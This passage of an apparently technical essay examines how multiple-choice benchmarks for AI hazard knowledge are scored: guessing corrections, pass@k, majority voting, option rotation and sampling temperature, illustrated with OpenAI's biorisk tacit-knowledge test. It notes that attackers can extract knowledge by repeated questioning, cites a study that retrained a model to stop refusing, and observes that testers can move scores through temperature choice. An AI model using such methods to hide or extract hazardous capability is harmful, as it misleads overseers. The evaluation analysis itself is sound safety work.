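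If the number of options varies within a test, the correction has to be applied question by question, and it can then change the order of models. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, uses this version. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer loses $1/(m-1)$ points, where $m$ is the number of options for that question. Suppose two models each answer one of two questions correctly. The model that gets the two-option question right and the ten-option question wrong scores $1 - 1/9$, or about 0.89. The model that does the reverse scores $1 - 1 = 0$, even though its result is more impressive, since a lucky guess among ten options is much rarer. Blind guessing has an expected score of zero on every question, so the rule is fair on average, but a wrong answer loses nine times as many points on a two-option question as on a ten-option one.

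Any version of the correction also needs the right guessing floor, which is not always $1/m$. In Vietnam's school-leaving exam, some questions consist of four true-or-false statements, and three correct judgements earn half a point instead of three quarters. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, calculate that random guessing earns an average of 0.306 points on such a question. Over a whole exam, the guessing floor runs from 19.75 percent in mathematics to 27.25 percent in subjects such as history. Because the answer keys were uneven, a candidate who answered every such question "true, true, false, false" without reading it would have beaten random guessing on 18 of 20 exams. On English-language benchmarks, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) warns that flaws in the questions can let models guess answers they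 don't know. If a model can pick out the right option by its length or wording, its real floor is above $1/m$, and a correction based on $1/m$ removes too little.

### Partial knowledge and misconceptions

The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". He still defended formula scoring because, under a different assumption, he found it clearly superior to counting right answers. Under that assumption, though, the corrected score can no longer be read as the share of questions the test-taker knows.

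Partial knowledge makes the corrected score too high. Without its 20 misconception questions, the constructed test has 50 known and 30 unknown questions, so the model knows 62.5 percent of the answers. If it guesses evenly among the four options on the unknown questions, its mean accuracy is 68.1 percent, which corrects to 57.5 percent. The corrected score is 5 points too low because of slips on known questions. If the model can instead rule out two options on each unknown question and guesses between the other two, it gets an average of 15 of them right instead of 7.5. Its mean accuracy rises to 77.5 percent and its corrected score to 70 percent, although it still knows only 62.5 percent of the answers.

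The extra credit is partly deserved, because ruling out two options takes some knowledge, but an attacker has no list of options to narrow down.

Misconceptions make the corrected score too low. On the full constructed test, the model's mean accuracy of 55.7 percent corrects to

$$\frac{0.557 - 0.25}{0.75} = 0.409,$$

or 40.9 percent, although the model knows half the answers. The known questions contribute 46 points after correction, so slips account for 4 of the missing points. The unknown questions contribute nothing, as intended. The 20 misconception questions contribute −5.1 points. The model gets them right 6 percent of the time, well below the 25 percent that a guesser would manage, so the formula subtracts lucky guesses that the model never made.

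Frary (1980), in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, analysed students who guess whenever the scoring method makes it worthwhile. Additional guessing left the expected score on a question unchanged in some cases and lowered it in others.

Both errors can occur on the same test and offset each other. If the model can rule out two options on the 30 unknown questions and also holds its 20 misconceptions, its mean accuracy is 63.2 percent and its corrected score is 50.9 percent. The corrected score almost equals the share it knows only because the error from partial knowledge happens to cancel the losses from misconceptions and slips. A plausible corrected score is therefore not evidence that the assumption behind it holds.

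### Correcting pass@k

The same reasoning extends to pass@k. Under the know-or-guess assumption, the model solves every question it knows and solves the others as often as a blind guesser would. If $P$ is the observed pass@k and $f$ its guessing floor, the corrected score is

$$\frac{P - f}{1 - f} = 1 - \frac{1 - P}{(1 - 1/m)^k}.$$

The right-hand side compares two failure rates: the share of questions the model misses on every attempt, and the share a blind guesser would miss on every attempt. On the constructed test it gives these results:

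| Attempts ($k$) | Model's pass@k | Room above the floor (points) | Factor that multiplies errors | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.7% | 75.0 | 1.3 | 40.9% |
| 4 | 74.9% | 31.6 | 3.2 | 20.6% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 5.6 | 17.8 | −121% |

Over ten attempts, the model misses 12.5 percent of the questions every time, 2.2 times the 5.6 percent a guesser would miss, so its corrected score is about −1.2. Each known question still adds one point, but each misconception question now subtracts about 8.6, so the 20 misconception questions outweigh the 50 known ones. The best pass@8 that Le and colleagues reported on GPQA-Diamond would correct to −1.17 if the models saw the four options.

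Even for a model without misconceptions, the corrected pass@10 is too noisy to be of much use. If a model knows exactly half of a 100-question test, always answers those questions correctly and guesses evenly on the rest, its pass@10 averages 97.2 percent and varies by about 1.6 points between batches of attempts because of luck in guessing. Pure guessing gives an average pass@10 only 5.6 points below a perfect score, so the correction multiplies this variation by almost 18, to about 29 points. A single question solved by luck raises the corrected score by 18 points. The mean accuracy from the same 1,000 attempts varies by about 1 point, or 1.3 after correction, so averaging the attempts gives a far more precise estimate.

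### Answering until correct

The correction for partial knowledge needs more information than a single answer provides. One way to get it is to let test-takers keep answering until they find the right option, and to record the number of tries. *Check The Scoreboard* credits this procedure to a 1982 paper by Rand Wilcox. For paper tests, Slepkov (2013), in *Integrated Testlets and the Immediate Feedback Assessment Technique*, describes answer cards with a waxy coating over a box for each option, as on a lottery ticket. Students scratch off the box they have chosen. A star means the answer is right. Otherwise, they reconsider and scratch again.

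Teachers usually give partial credit based on the number of tries, so guessing still earns points. In Slepkov's final exam for a physics course, a right answer earned full marks on the first try and 30 percent on the second. With four options, blind guessing under this scheme earns $0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.3$, or 32.5 percent, on average. *Check The Scoreboard* lowers the credit in equal steps from 1 for the first try to 0 for the last, so a guesser averages 50 percent on four options.

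The tries are more useful for estimating what the test-taker knows. Suppose that on each question the test-taker rules out some wrong options, possibly none, and guesses evenly among those that remain. Let $q_r$ be the share of questions on which $r$ options remain, so that $q_1$ is the share of questions known. With $r$ options left, the right one is equally likely to come up on each of the first $r$ tries. The shares of questions right on the first and second tries are then

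$$A_1 = q_1 + \frac{q_2}{2} + \frac{q_3}{3} + \frac{q_4}{4}, \qquad A_2 = \frac{q_2}{2} + \frac{q_3}{3} + \frac{q_4}{4},$$

and subtracting gives $A_1 - A_2 = q_1$. Every lucky first try has an equally likely counterpart on the second, so the difference removes the luck, however many options the test-taker ruled out.

With language models, scores from repeated attempts also depend on how readily a model changes an answer after being told it is wrong. *Check The Scoreboard* found that models differed widely in this on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. GPT-4.1 scored 39.4 percent in the ordinary way and 80.5 percent when answering until correct, which moved it from 17th place to 4th. GPT-5 Nano, which was among the models least likely to change an answer, rose only from 59.7 to 61.1 percent and fell from 4th to 13th. The procedure also costs more to run, because the median input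 on these questions grew from about 1,600 tokens to almost 46,000.

Ranking the model's label probabilities avoids both problems. After a single pass, the tester can treat the most probable label as the first try and the next most probable as the second. The known share is the share of questions on which the right label ranks first, minus the share on which it ranks second. This works even if the model doesn't guess perfectly evenly, as long as the right option is equally likely to hold any rank among those the model can't rule out. A well-shuffled answer key helps to ensure that. Reflection AI computed all four label probabilities for each chemistry question, so it could have made this estimate without running the model again, but it reports only how often the top label was right.

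On the constructed test without the misconception questions, the right label ranks first on all 50 known questions and on about 7.5 of the 30 unknown ones, and it ranks second on another 7.5. The estimate is

$$\frac{57.5}{80} - \frac{7.5}{80} = 0.719 - 0.094 = 0.625,$$

which is correct. It stays correct if the model can rule out two options on each unknown question, since the two shares become 0.8125 and 0.1875. The classical formula, applied to the same top-ranked labels, would give 0.75.

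With the misconception questions included, the estimate is too low. The model gives a wrong option 90 percent on each of these 20 questions and the right option 6 percent, so the right label ranks second every time. The estimate becomes

$$\frac{57.5}{100} - \frac{27.5}{100} = 0.575 - 0.275 = 0.30,$$

although the model knows half the answers. Each misconception question cancels out a known one. The ranks are the same as those of a model that knows 30 answers, has narrowed 40 questions down to two options and guesses blindly on the other 30, so no calculation based on ranks alone can tell the two models apart. The probabilities can. A model torn between two options gives each about 50 percent, whereas this one gives 90 percent to a wrong answer.

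### How wrong answers spread

Wrong answers that pile up on one option suggest a misconception, and wrong answers that scatter suggest guessing. Physics teachers have used this idea for some time to find out what a class has misunderstood. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, measure the scatter with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. If $p_i$ is the share of the wrong answers that went to wrong option $i$, the effective number of wrong options in use is

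$$D' = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

On a four-option question, $D'$ is 3 if the wrong answers are spread evenly across the three wrong options and 1 if they all fall on the same one. Dividing $D'$ by the number of wrong options makes it comparable across questions with different numbers of options.

Diener and colleagues tried the measure on a standard 47-question mechanics test taken by two groups of physics students in Botswana, 48 in one year and 206 in the next. Most did badly. On seven low-scoring questions, the wrong answers were highly concentrated in both groups, with scaled values of 0.40 or less. About 81 percent of the wrong answers in the first group and 79 percent in the second matched a misconception that earlier researchers had documented in interviews. On four other low-scoring questions, which the test's guide excludes from scoring, the wrong answers were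 more scattered, with values from 0.50 to 0.84. Ranking the questions by scatter gave fairly similar results in the two groups, with a correlation of 0.78.

In 13 of 14 comparisons across the seven questions, students who answered wrong were more likely to choose the documented misconception if they had higher total scores. Misconceptions may therefore accompany greater knowledge of a subject. If the same is true of language models, the corrected scores of fairly knowledgeable models could be among the most distorted.

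A low value is better evidence than a high one, because answers can be scattered without guessing. A misconception may fit several wrong options, or several options may be equally tempting. Concentrated answers can also come from an error in the answer key. This matters for hazard tests because a model that keeps giving the same answer to a miskeyed question may be right even though it is marked wrong.

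A tester can apply the measure to a language model by using one model's repeated attempts in place of a class's answers. On the constructed test, $D'$ is 3 on both the known and the unknown questions, because slips are spread as evenly over the wrong options as guesses are. Accuracy is 94 percent on the known questions and 25 percent on the unknown ones. On the misconception questions, accuracy is 6 percent and $D'$ is 1.23. The number of attempts has to be large enough, because a blind guesser's first two wrong answers are the same option one time in three, which looks like a misconception.

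A cruder rule is enough to correct the estimate from label ranks. The tester makes ten attempts at each question and flags those on which the same wrong option comes up at least eight times. This flags 93 percent of the constructed misconception questions and about one in 800 of the unknown ones. If the tester counts the flagged questions as not known and applies the rank difference to the rest, the estimated known share rises from 30 percent to 48.6 percent, close to the true 50 percent.

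The rule works well here partly because the constructed misconceptions are so strong. A model that picks the same wrong option 60 percent of the time would pick it at least eight times in ten attempts on only 17 percent of such questions. Lowering the threshold to six would flag 63 percent of them, but also about 6 percent of the questions on which the model is only guessing.

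## Majority voting across attempts

Pass@k is based on the assumption that someone can pick out the right answer among several, which on a multiple-choice test requires the answer key. Majority voting doesn't require the key, so an attacker can ask a model the same question 30 times and take the most common answer as easily as a tester can. A majority-vote score therefore measures something a user could do.

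### How consensus@k works

To calculate consensus@k, a tester does the following for each question:

1. Ask the question $k$ times, each time in a fresh conversation, so that the attempts are independent.
2. Count how often each option comes up. If the order of the options changes between attempts, count by the text of the option and not by its letter.
3. Take the option with the most votes, and settle ties by a rule fixed in advance.
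4. Compare that option with the answer key.

The rule for handling ties affects how well a blind guesser scores. When the guesser makes ten attempts at a four-option question, two or more options tie for the lead 28 percent of the time. If the tester picks one of the leaders at random, the guesser's expected score is 25 percent at any $k$, because no option has an advantage. If the tester counts a tie as correct whenever the right option is among the leaders, the expected score at ten attempts rises to 33.6 percent. If every tie counts as wrong, it falls to 18.0 percent. With two attempts, counting a tie as correct when it includes the right option is equivalent to pass@2, because an option chosen even once is at least tied for the lead.

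For multiple-response questions, the tester must also decide whether to vote on complete selections or on each statement separately. Suppose statements A, B and C are true, and three attempts select A and B, A and C, and B and C. Voting on complete selections gives a three-way tie between wrong answers. Voting on each statement gives A, B and C two votes out of three each, so the combined answer is correct although no single attempt was. This can't happen on a single-select question, where the winning option always comes from one of the attempts, so consensus@k can never exceed pass@k.

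### What more votes do

As $k$ grows, the share of attempts that go to each option approaches that option's probability in the answer distribution. The option with the highest probability, the favourite, then wins almost every time. If $p$ is the probability of the right option and $q$ that of its strongest rival, the chance that the vote is right tends to

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p > q,\\ 0 & \text{if } p < q. \end{cases}$$

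If the correct option is tied with others for the highest probability, breaking tied votes at random gives it the same chance of winning as each of them.

Suppose a model answers two four-option questions. On the first, it picks the right option with probability 0.4 and each wrong option with probability 0.2. On the second, it picks the right option with probability 0.3, one wrong option with probability 0.5 and each of the other two with probability 0.1.

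| Attempts ($k$) | Consensus@k, question 1 | Consensus@k, question 2 | Average consensus@k | Average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 44.8% | 28.2% | 36.5% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 61.7% | 22.7% | 42.2% | 98.3% |
| 100 | about 99% | about 1% | about 50% | 100% |

On the first question, the model only modestly favors the right option, but voting makes that option nearly certain to be chosen. The majority vote on the second question is wrong, even though the model gives the right answer three times in ten.

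Ten votes are too few to settle either question, because the favourite's lead grows in proportion to $k$ while the random scatter grows with the square root of $k$. A gap of 0.2 in probability between two options takes about 100 attempts to show reliably, and a gap of 0.02 takes about 10,000. At the values of $k$ that testers use, consensus@k depends partly on chance when the top options are almost equally likely, so a report should state $k$.

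On both the known and the misconception questions in the constructed test, the model picks one option far more often than the others, so three attempts are enough to bring its score to 57.4 percent. With more votes, the score stays at 57.5 percent. Luck on the 30 unknown questions still contributes between 5.4 and 10.1 points at ten attempts, depending on the tie rule.

The 57.5 percent matches the model's single-pass score, because the most probable label is the favourite. For a model that answers without reasoning, lowering the sampling temperature doesn't change the favourite either. The second constructed model has a probability of 0.557 of answering any question correctly, so it favours the right option on every question, and its consensus@k tends to 100 percent as k grows. With enough votes, the gap between the two models is 42.5 points, compared with 12.5 points under pass@10.

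### Juries and lines of reasoning

The mathematics of majority voting dates back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a jury choosing between two verdicts. If each juror independently has a better than even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. If each has a worse than even chance, it falls towards zero. Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the result in 2001 to several options, where the one with the most votes wins. The right option then only has to be more likely to be chosen than each of the others, even if its probability is below half, which is why 0.4 was enough on the first question.

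The theorem applies to one question at a time, not to the average over a whole test. The constructed model is right on 55.7 percent of its attempts, and even a large vote raises its score only to 57.5 percent, because the model is nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others. Applying the theorem to the average would wrongly predict a score close to 100 percent. More votes make the model's preferred answer to each question clearer, but they can't change which answer it prefers.

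Voting became a standard way of using language models in 2022, when Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency. The model reasons through the same problem several times, and the tester keeps the most common final answer. This improved results on arithmetic and common-sense problems. It works because different sound arguments tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. In the notation used earlier, the vote estimates which label has the highest $p(\ell \mid x)$ after summing over all lines of reasoning $r$. For a model that reasons before answering, voting can therefore find the most probable answer when a single pass would miss it.

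### When voting lowers the score

Voting raises the total score only if the gains on questions where the model favours the right option outweigh the losses elsewhere. It should therefore work poorly on questions designed around common mistakes. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) incidentally tested this in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*. They made many versions of each question by shuffling the options, replacing a wrong option with "none of the above", or pairing the right option with a single wrong one. They then compared the average accuracy over all versions with a majority rule that counts a question as solved if the model gets more than half of its versions right.

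Cavalin and colleagues found that the majority rule raised the scores of all four models they tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 2 to 8 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of a misconception, it lowered all four scores by 2 to 4 points. The TruthfulQA result depends on how ties are treated. The majority rule counts a question as unsolved if the model gets exactly half of the versions right. When they counted those questions as solved, the changes on TruthfulQA were −1, +2, −3 and 0 points, so the treatment of ties had about as much effect as the voting. All four models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

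### Votes on hazard questions

OpenAI has used voting on a private multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which it built with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The questions cover all five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. To answer some of them, a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. Only people who have tried the protocol themselves know the answers to others.

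In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the model scores 69 percent on this test by consensus@10. For questions from its own job interviews, OpenAI reported pass@100 on the coding problems (95 percent) and consensus@32 on the multiple-choice ones (61 percent).

The number of votes later rose for biology as well. In a comparison of safety testing at seven developers, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, recorded that OpenAI scored its multiple-choice biorisk questions by consensus@32, and it cited the system card for the o3 and o4-mini models. The running text of that card's biology section doesn't mention the rule, so a reader could easily mistake the scores for ordinary accuracy.

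Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) also tested whether extra votes help. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they estimated what a well-funded attacker could get out of gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download. They retrained it to stop refusing and to do as well as possible on biology with the help of a web browser. Increasing the number of votes did not improve its score on the tacit-knowledge test, and they concluded that voting was not an effective way to elicit more ability.

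If gpt-oss had resembled the second constructed model, with a moderate preference for the right option on every question, its score would have climbed steeply. Its curve was flat, closer to that of the first model, which gains less than two points, so most of its wrong answers were probably stable preferences rather than slips. Gains on some questions may instead have cancelled losses on others. Wallace and colleagues also ran the model at its highest reasoning setting, and a model that checks its work at length may settle on its favourite answer within a single attempt. A model that answers quickly could still benefit from a vote.

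Consensus@k is therefore an easy check for a tester who wants the worst case. If it is no higher than mean accuracy, the model has little inconsistent knowledge that a user could recover by repeating the question. If it is much higher, mean accuracy understates how accurate the answers from repeated questioning could be.

### Comparing a model's vote with the experts' vote

When OpenAI launched o1-preview in 2024, it gave no expert score for the tacit-knowledge test, which makes the model's score of about 69 percent hard to interpret. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the company's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests published the following month, pointed out that this score might already match the experts'. Other difficult tests contain many flawed questions, so even an expert can score well below 100 percent on them.

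That December, in the system card for the full o1 model, OpenAI (2024) reported that the median expert scored 57 percent and the experts' consensus scored 80 percent. Every model tested beat the median and none beat the consensus, so the critique was right about individual experts but wrong about experts as a group. Wallace and colleagues define the consensus as the most common answer among the experts, which makes it consensus@k with people in place of attempts. The experts all had a PhD in a relevant field such as virology and at least a year of laboratory work.

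OpenAI has since added a third baseline, the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63 percent. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, every model in the chart except o3-mini exceeded that score. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), all the models scored above 63 percent, but none scored above the 80 percent expert baseline. A model can therefore outscore at least four in five experts and still fall short of the higher baseline.

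Model and expert scores should be compared under the same scoring rule. GPT-4o's 69 percent came from a vote over ten attempts at each question, so the fair comparison is with the experts' 80 percent, which also came from a vote. The experts' median of 57 percent is for individuals who had one try at each question, so it should be compared with a model's mean accuracy.

Comparing a majority vote over one model's attempts with a majority vote among experts isn't quite like for like. Voting raised the experts' score from a median of 57 percent to 80 percent but did nothing for gpt-oss. This is probably because people who have worked with different protocols make different mistakes, so the right answer usually gets the most votes, whereas repeated attempts by one model share the same gaps. A vote among several different models would be a closer parallel to a panel of experts. A single model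 that scored 80 percent would match the pooled experience of a whole group, which is a high bar for a test meant to find out whether a model could stand in for the one expert a novice lacks. A score of 80 percent is also not a ceiling, since the experts' most common answer was wrong on one question in five. The majority may well be wrong on a question that only a few people have the experience to answer.

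In 2026, OpenAI reported models scoring above the 80 percent bar on the tacit-knowledge test, but only if refusals count as right answers. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, published in March, gives this result for GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, published in May, gives it for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI reports scores with and without counting refusals as right, to avoid underestimating a model that refuses questions it could answer correctly.

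Suppose a model answers 76 of 100 questions correctly, gets 14 wrong and refuses 10. It scores 76 percent if refusals count as wrong and 86 percent if they count as right, and the true figure lies somewhere between. If it would have done as well on the refused questions as on the rest, it would score 84.4 percent. Refusals also complicate a vote. If 14 of 32 attempts are refusals, 12 pick the right option and 6 pick a wrong one, the question counts as a refusal if refusals can win the vote and as a right answer if they can't. The biology sections of the two 2026 cards don't state in their text whether the scores come from votes, so a reader can't tell whether the model and the experts were scored by the same rule.

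The labels on expert baselines can also change. ProtocolQA is a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols that OpenAI converted to short written answers. In the o1 card, OpenAI reported the consensus score of 19 scientists as 57 percent. From the o3 card onwards, it reported the consensus as 54 percent, but Wallace and colleagues describe 54 percent as the score of the 80th-percentile expert. Beating a group's consensus is different from beating one strong expert. Written answers also have no letters to count, so someone has to decide which replies agree before there can be a consensus.

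### Requiring the right answer every time

A majority is a lenient standard. Cavalin and colleagues argue that a model which really knows an answer should give it however the options are arranged, and their measure lets the tester choose how strict to be. If a model gets a share $R_i$ of the versions of question $i$ right, its score at threshold $c$ is the share of questions for which $R_i$ is at least $c$:

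$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[R_i \geq c].$$

They applied it to MedQA, 1,273 five-option questions from US medical licensing exams, with 26 versions of each.

| Model | Original questions, one attempt | At least half of versions right | At least 80% right | All right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 91% | 84% | 73% |
| MedLlama3 | 74% | 75% | 49% | 18% |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 73% | 80% | 60% | 31% |
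| BioMistral | 38% | 61% | 33% | 11% |

MedLlama3 and BioMedical Llama3 perform equally well on the original questions, but BioMedical Llama3 is much more consistent. GPT-4o's score drops by only 12 points when it must answer correctly every time.

The lenient column is harder to interpret because the versions differ in difficulty. Eight of the 26 have two options and eight have three, so random guessing would average 33.3 percent across the versions, compared with 20 percent on the originals. The better odds of guessing correctly probably explain much of BioMistral's jump from 38 to 61 percent. When Cavalin and colleagues kept only the ten versions with five options, BioMistral got more than half of them right on 38 percent of the questions, the same as its original score.

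A simpler form of the idea is to rotate the options. The tester asks a four-option question four times and moves each option along one place every time, so that the right answer appears once as A, once as B, once as C and once as D. A model that always answers A is then right exactly once in four. For a blind guesser, the chance of at least $j$ right answers in $M$ attempts with $m$ options is

$$\sum_{i=j}^{M}\binom{M}{i}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{i}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{M-i}.$$

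The chance of guessing a four-option question correctly on all four attempts is $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256. Requiring four correct answers therefore lowers the guessing floor from 25 percent to 0.4 percent. Requiring at least three gives a floor of 5.1 percent.

On the constructed test, if rotation leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Known (50) | Unknown (30) | Misconception (20) | Score |
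|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer, many attempts | 50.00 | 7.50 | 0.00 | 57.5% |
| At least three of four right | 49.00 | 1.52 | 0.02 | 50.5% |
| All four right | 39.04 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 39.2% |

Requiring three correct answers out of four gives a score very close to the 50 questions the model knows. Requiring four out of four removes almost all lucky guesses, but it also removes 11 known questions, because a model that answers known questions wrong 6 percent of the time gets all four right only 78 percent of the time. The loss grows with more attempts, and if the model had to be right ten times out of ten, only about 27 of the 50 would count. Cavalin and colleagues use the score when every answer must be correct as a proxy for what a model knows, which would be a serious underestimate here.

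Their measure and rotation share another weakness. The floor of 1 in 256 assumes that the model guesses independently each time. But a model without the relevant knowledge may still favor one option because of its wording, wherever it appears in the list, and so choose it in all four rotations. If the right answers are unrelated to the wording, the model will answer about a quarter of such questions correctly in every rotation. Rotation therefore removes luck that comes from position or random sampling, but not luck from a fixed preference that happens to match the key.

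How strict a rule should be depends on which mistake would be worse. Someone who wants to show that a model definitely has hazardous knowledge should require right answers in every rotation. A developer who wants to show that a model lacks it should use a less strict rule, because a strict one lowers the score of a model that knows the answer but occasionally gets it wrong. Those errors would hardly affect an attacker who asks several times and takes the most common reply.

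## Sampling temperature and the number of runs

Pass@k and consensus@k both depend on how much a model's answers vary between attempts. Testers can change that variation by adjusting the sampling temperature, which can move a pass@k score by tens of points without changing what the model has learned.

### How temperature changes a single choice

A language model calculates its token probabilities from raw scores called logits. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula. If $l_j$ is the logit of token $j$, then at temperature $T$ the model picks that token with probability

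$$p_j(T) = \frac{e^{l_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ this gives the model's ordinary probabilities $p_j$, which are proportional to $e^{l_j}$. Dividing the logits by $T$ therefore amounts to raising each ordinary probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_j(T) = \frac{p_j^{1/T}}{\sum_i p_i^{1/T}}.$$

If a model answers with a letter straight away, the formula applies directly to the options. For example, a model might give B 75 percent, A and C 10 percent each, and D 5 percent. At $T = 0.5$ the formula squares the probabilities before rescaling them, and B rises to 96 percent. At $T = 2$ it takes their square roots, and B falls to 50 percent, with 18 percent each for A and C and 13 percent for D. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely option approaches 100 percent, and software handles a setting of 0 by always picking the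 most probable token. As $T$ grows, the four options approach 25 percent each.

Changing the temperature doesn't change how the options rank by probability, because the larger of two numbers stays larger when both are raised to the same positive power. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, it remains the most probable at any temperature. Temperature only changes how often the model picks another answer.

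High temperatures make the four letters about equally likely relative to one another, but they also shift probability to the thousands of other tokens in a model's vocabulary. Suppose the four letters together have 80 percent of the probability and 1,000 other tokens share the rest equally. At $T = 2$ the letters' combined share drops to about 10 percent, so most replies would not be answers. Developers often exclude unlikely tokens with a second setting. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, and top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of them (the k here counts tokens, not attempts).

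### Temperature on the constructed test

The constructed model knows 50 of 100 answers, guesses on 30 and holds misconceptions on 20. If it answers with a letter straight away and never produces anything else, temperature affects its scores as follows:

| Temperature | Mean accuracy | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 57.5% | 79.2% |
| 1 | 55.7% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 45.6% | 95.1% |
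| 5 | 33.1% | 96.6% |
| Unlimited (even guessing) | 25.0% | 94.4% |

At $T = 2$ the model's chance of picking the right option on a known question falls from 94 to 70 percent, which lowers mean accuracy by about 12 points. On a misconception question the chance rises from 6 to 17 percent, which raises mean accuracy by about 2 points. With ten attempts the model still finds the right option on practically every known question, and the expected number of misconception questions it solves rises from 9.2 to 16.7. The higher temperature therefore raises pass@10 by more than 7 points while lowering mean accuracy.

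With the temperature close to 0, ten attempts produce ten copies of the same answer, so pass@10 falls to the single-attempt score. (The four options on the unknown questions are exactly equal by construction, and the formula would keep them equal at any temperature above 0. The first row assumes that the model leans slightly towards one of them, as a real model almost always does. A low enough temperature turns even a slight lean into a fixed answer.)

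Top-p sampling has a similar effect. With top-p at 0.8 and the temperature at 1, the most likely answer alone reaches the cut-off on the known and the misconception questions, so the model always gives that answer. Mean accuracy becomes 57.5 percent and pass@10 drops from 87.5 to 78.3 percent.

The model's knowledge is fixed at 50 answers in every row of the table. Mean accuracy hardly changes between temperatures of 0 and 1, the range most testers use, while pass@10 changes by 30 points. Pass@10 rises with temperature, so a developer who wanted a low score or a critic who wanted a high one could get it by choosing the temperature. Consensus@k is less open to this manipulation because the model's most likely answer to each question stays the same, although identifying it takes more votes at higher temperatures.

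### Why the formula fails for models that reason first

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, temperature affects every token of that reasoning as well as the final letter. The formula still describes how each token is sampled, but not the overall distribution of answers, which combines the results of many possible lines of reasoning.

Lowering the temperature can also change which answer is most likely. Suppose the first word of the model's reasoning commits it to one of three approaches. One has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to B, which is wrong. The other two have a probability of 0.3 each and always lead to C, which is right. At $T = 1$ the model answers C 60 percent of the time, so a majority vote over many runs would get the question right. At $T = 0.25$ it takes the first approach 61 percent of the time, so B becomes the most likely answer, and at $T = 0$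 it always answers B.

High temperatures cause a different problem, because errors accumulate over a long text. If each token has a 0.01 percent chance of derailing the argument, about 10 percent of attempts go wrong over 1,000 tokens. A temperature of 1.33 would raise the chance per token to about 0.1 percent, and 63 percent of attempts would go wrong. A modest increase in temperature can harm a reasoning model far more than the constructed test implies.

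So a tester can't calculate a reasoning model's scores at one temperature from its scores at another, and has to run the test again.

### What experiments have found

Renze and Guven tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 100 multiple-choice questions drawn from ten sets of problems in science, maths, law, medicine and other subjects. The models reasoned step by step and answered each question ten times at each temperature setting. Between temperatures of 0 and 1.0, accuracy did not change significantly for any model. Only GPT-3.5 was tested above 1.0. Its accuracy fell quickly and reached zero at about 1.6, where its text was incoherent. Random guessing would have scored higher, which is consistent with errors building up over a long text.

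The result is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems. The significance test treated the scores at each temperature as if they came from separate sets of questions, although every temperature used the same ones. With such a test, large differences in difficulty between questions hide small changes due to temperature. The p-value was above 0.95 for seven of the nine models, and values this close to 1 are typical of this mismatch between test and data.

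Renze and Guven also gave GPT-3.5 a larger exam with 100 questions from each of the ten sets. They again found no significant difference across temperatures overall, but accuracy did differ significantly on two sets, legal puzzles and school maths. They attributed this to the model getting each question right either every time or never at $T = 0$, while its answers varied at higher temperatures. Accuracy on individual questions changed while the average stayed about the same. Pass@10 could have changed considerably on those exams because it depends on this variation.

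*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more recent comparison, with a better test of significance and newer models. It uses 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A model gets full credit only if it recalls every documented answer without access to any sources. Four open models answered all the questions at $T = 0$ and at $T = 1$, with the same prompt and other settings. The share of full-credit answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. For gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of OpenAI's open model, the share was 22.49 percent at $T = 0$ and 22.67 percent at $T = 1$. Turning on reasoning raised the same model's score by 12.89 points.

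Many hazard questions require something close to recalling obscure facts, so the study is good evidence that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 has little effect on average scores. But the study's questions were open-ended, and Pan and colleagues did not measure the best of several attempts.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the chance of success depends on temperature. They tested four open models with up to about 20 billion parameters on programming problems, maths problems and a 15-option multiple-choice test about what characters in a story believe. For each question they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2.

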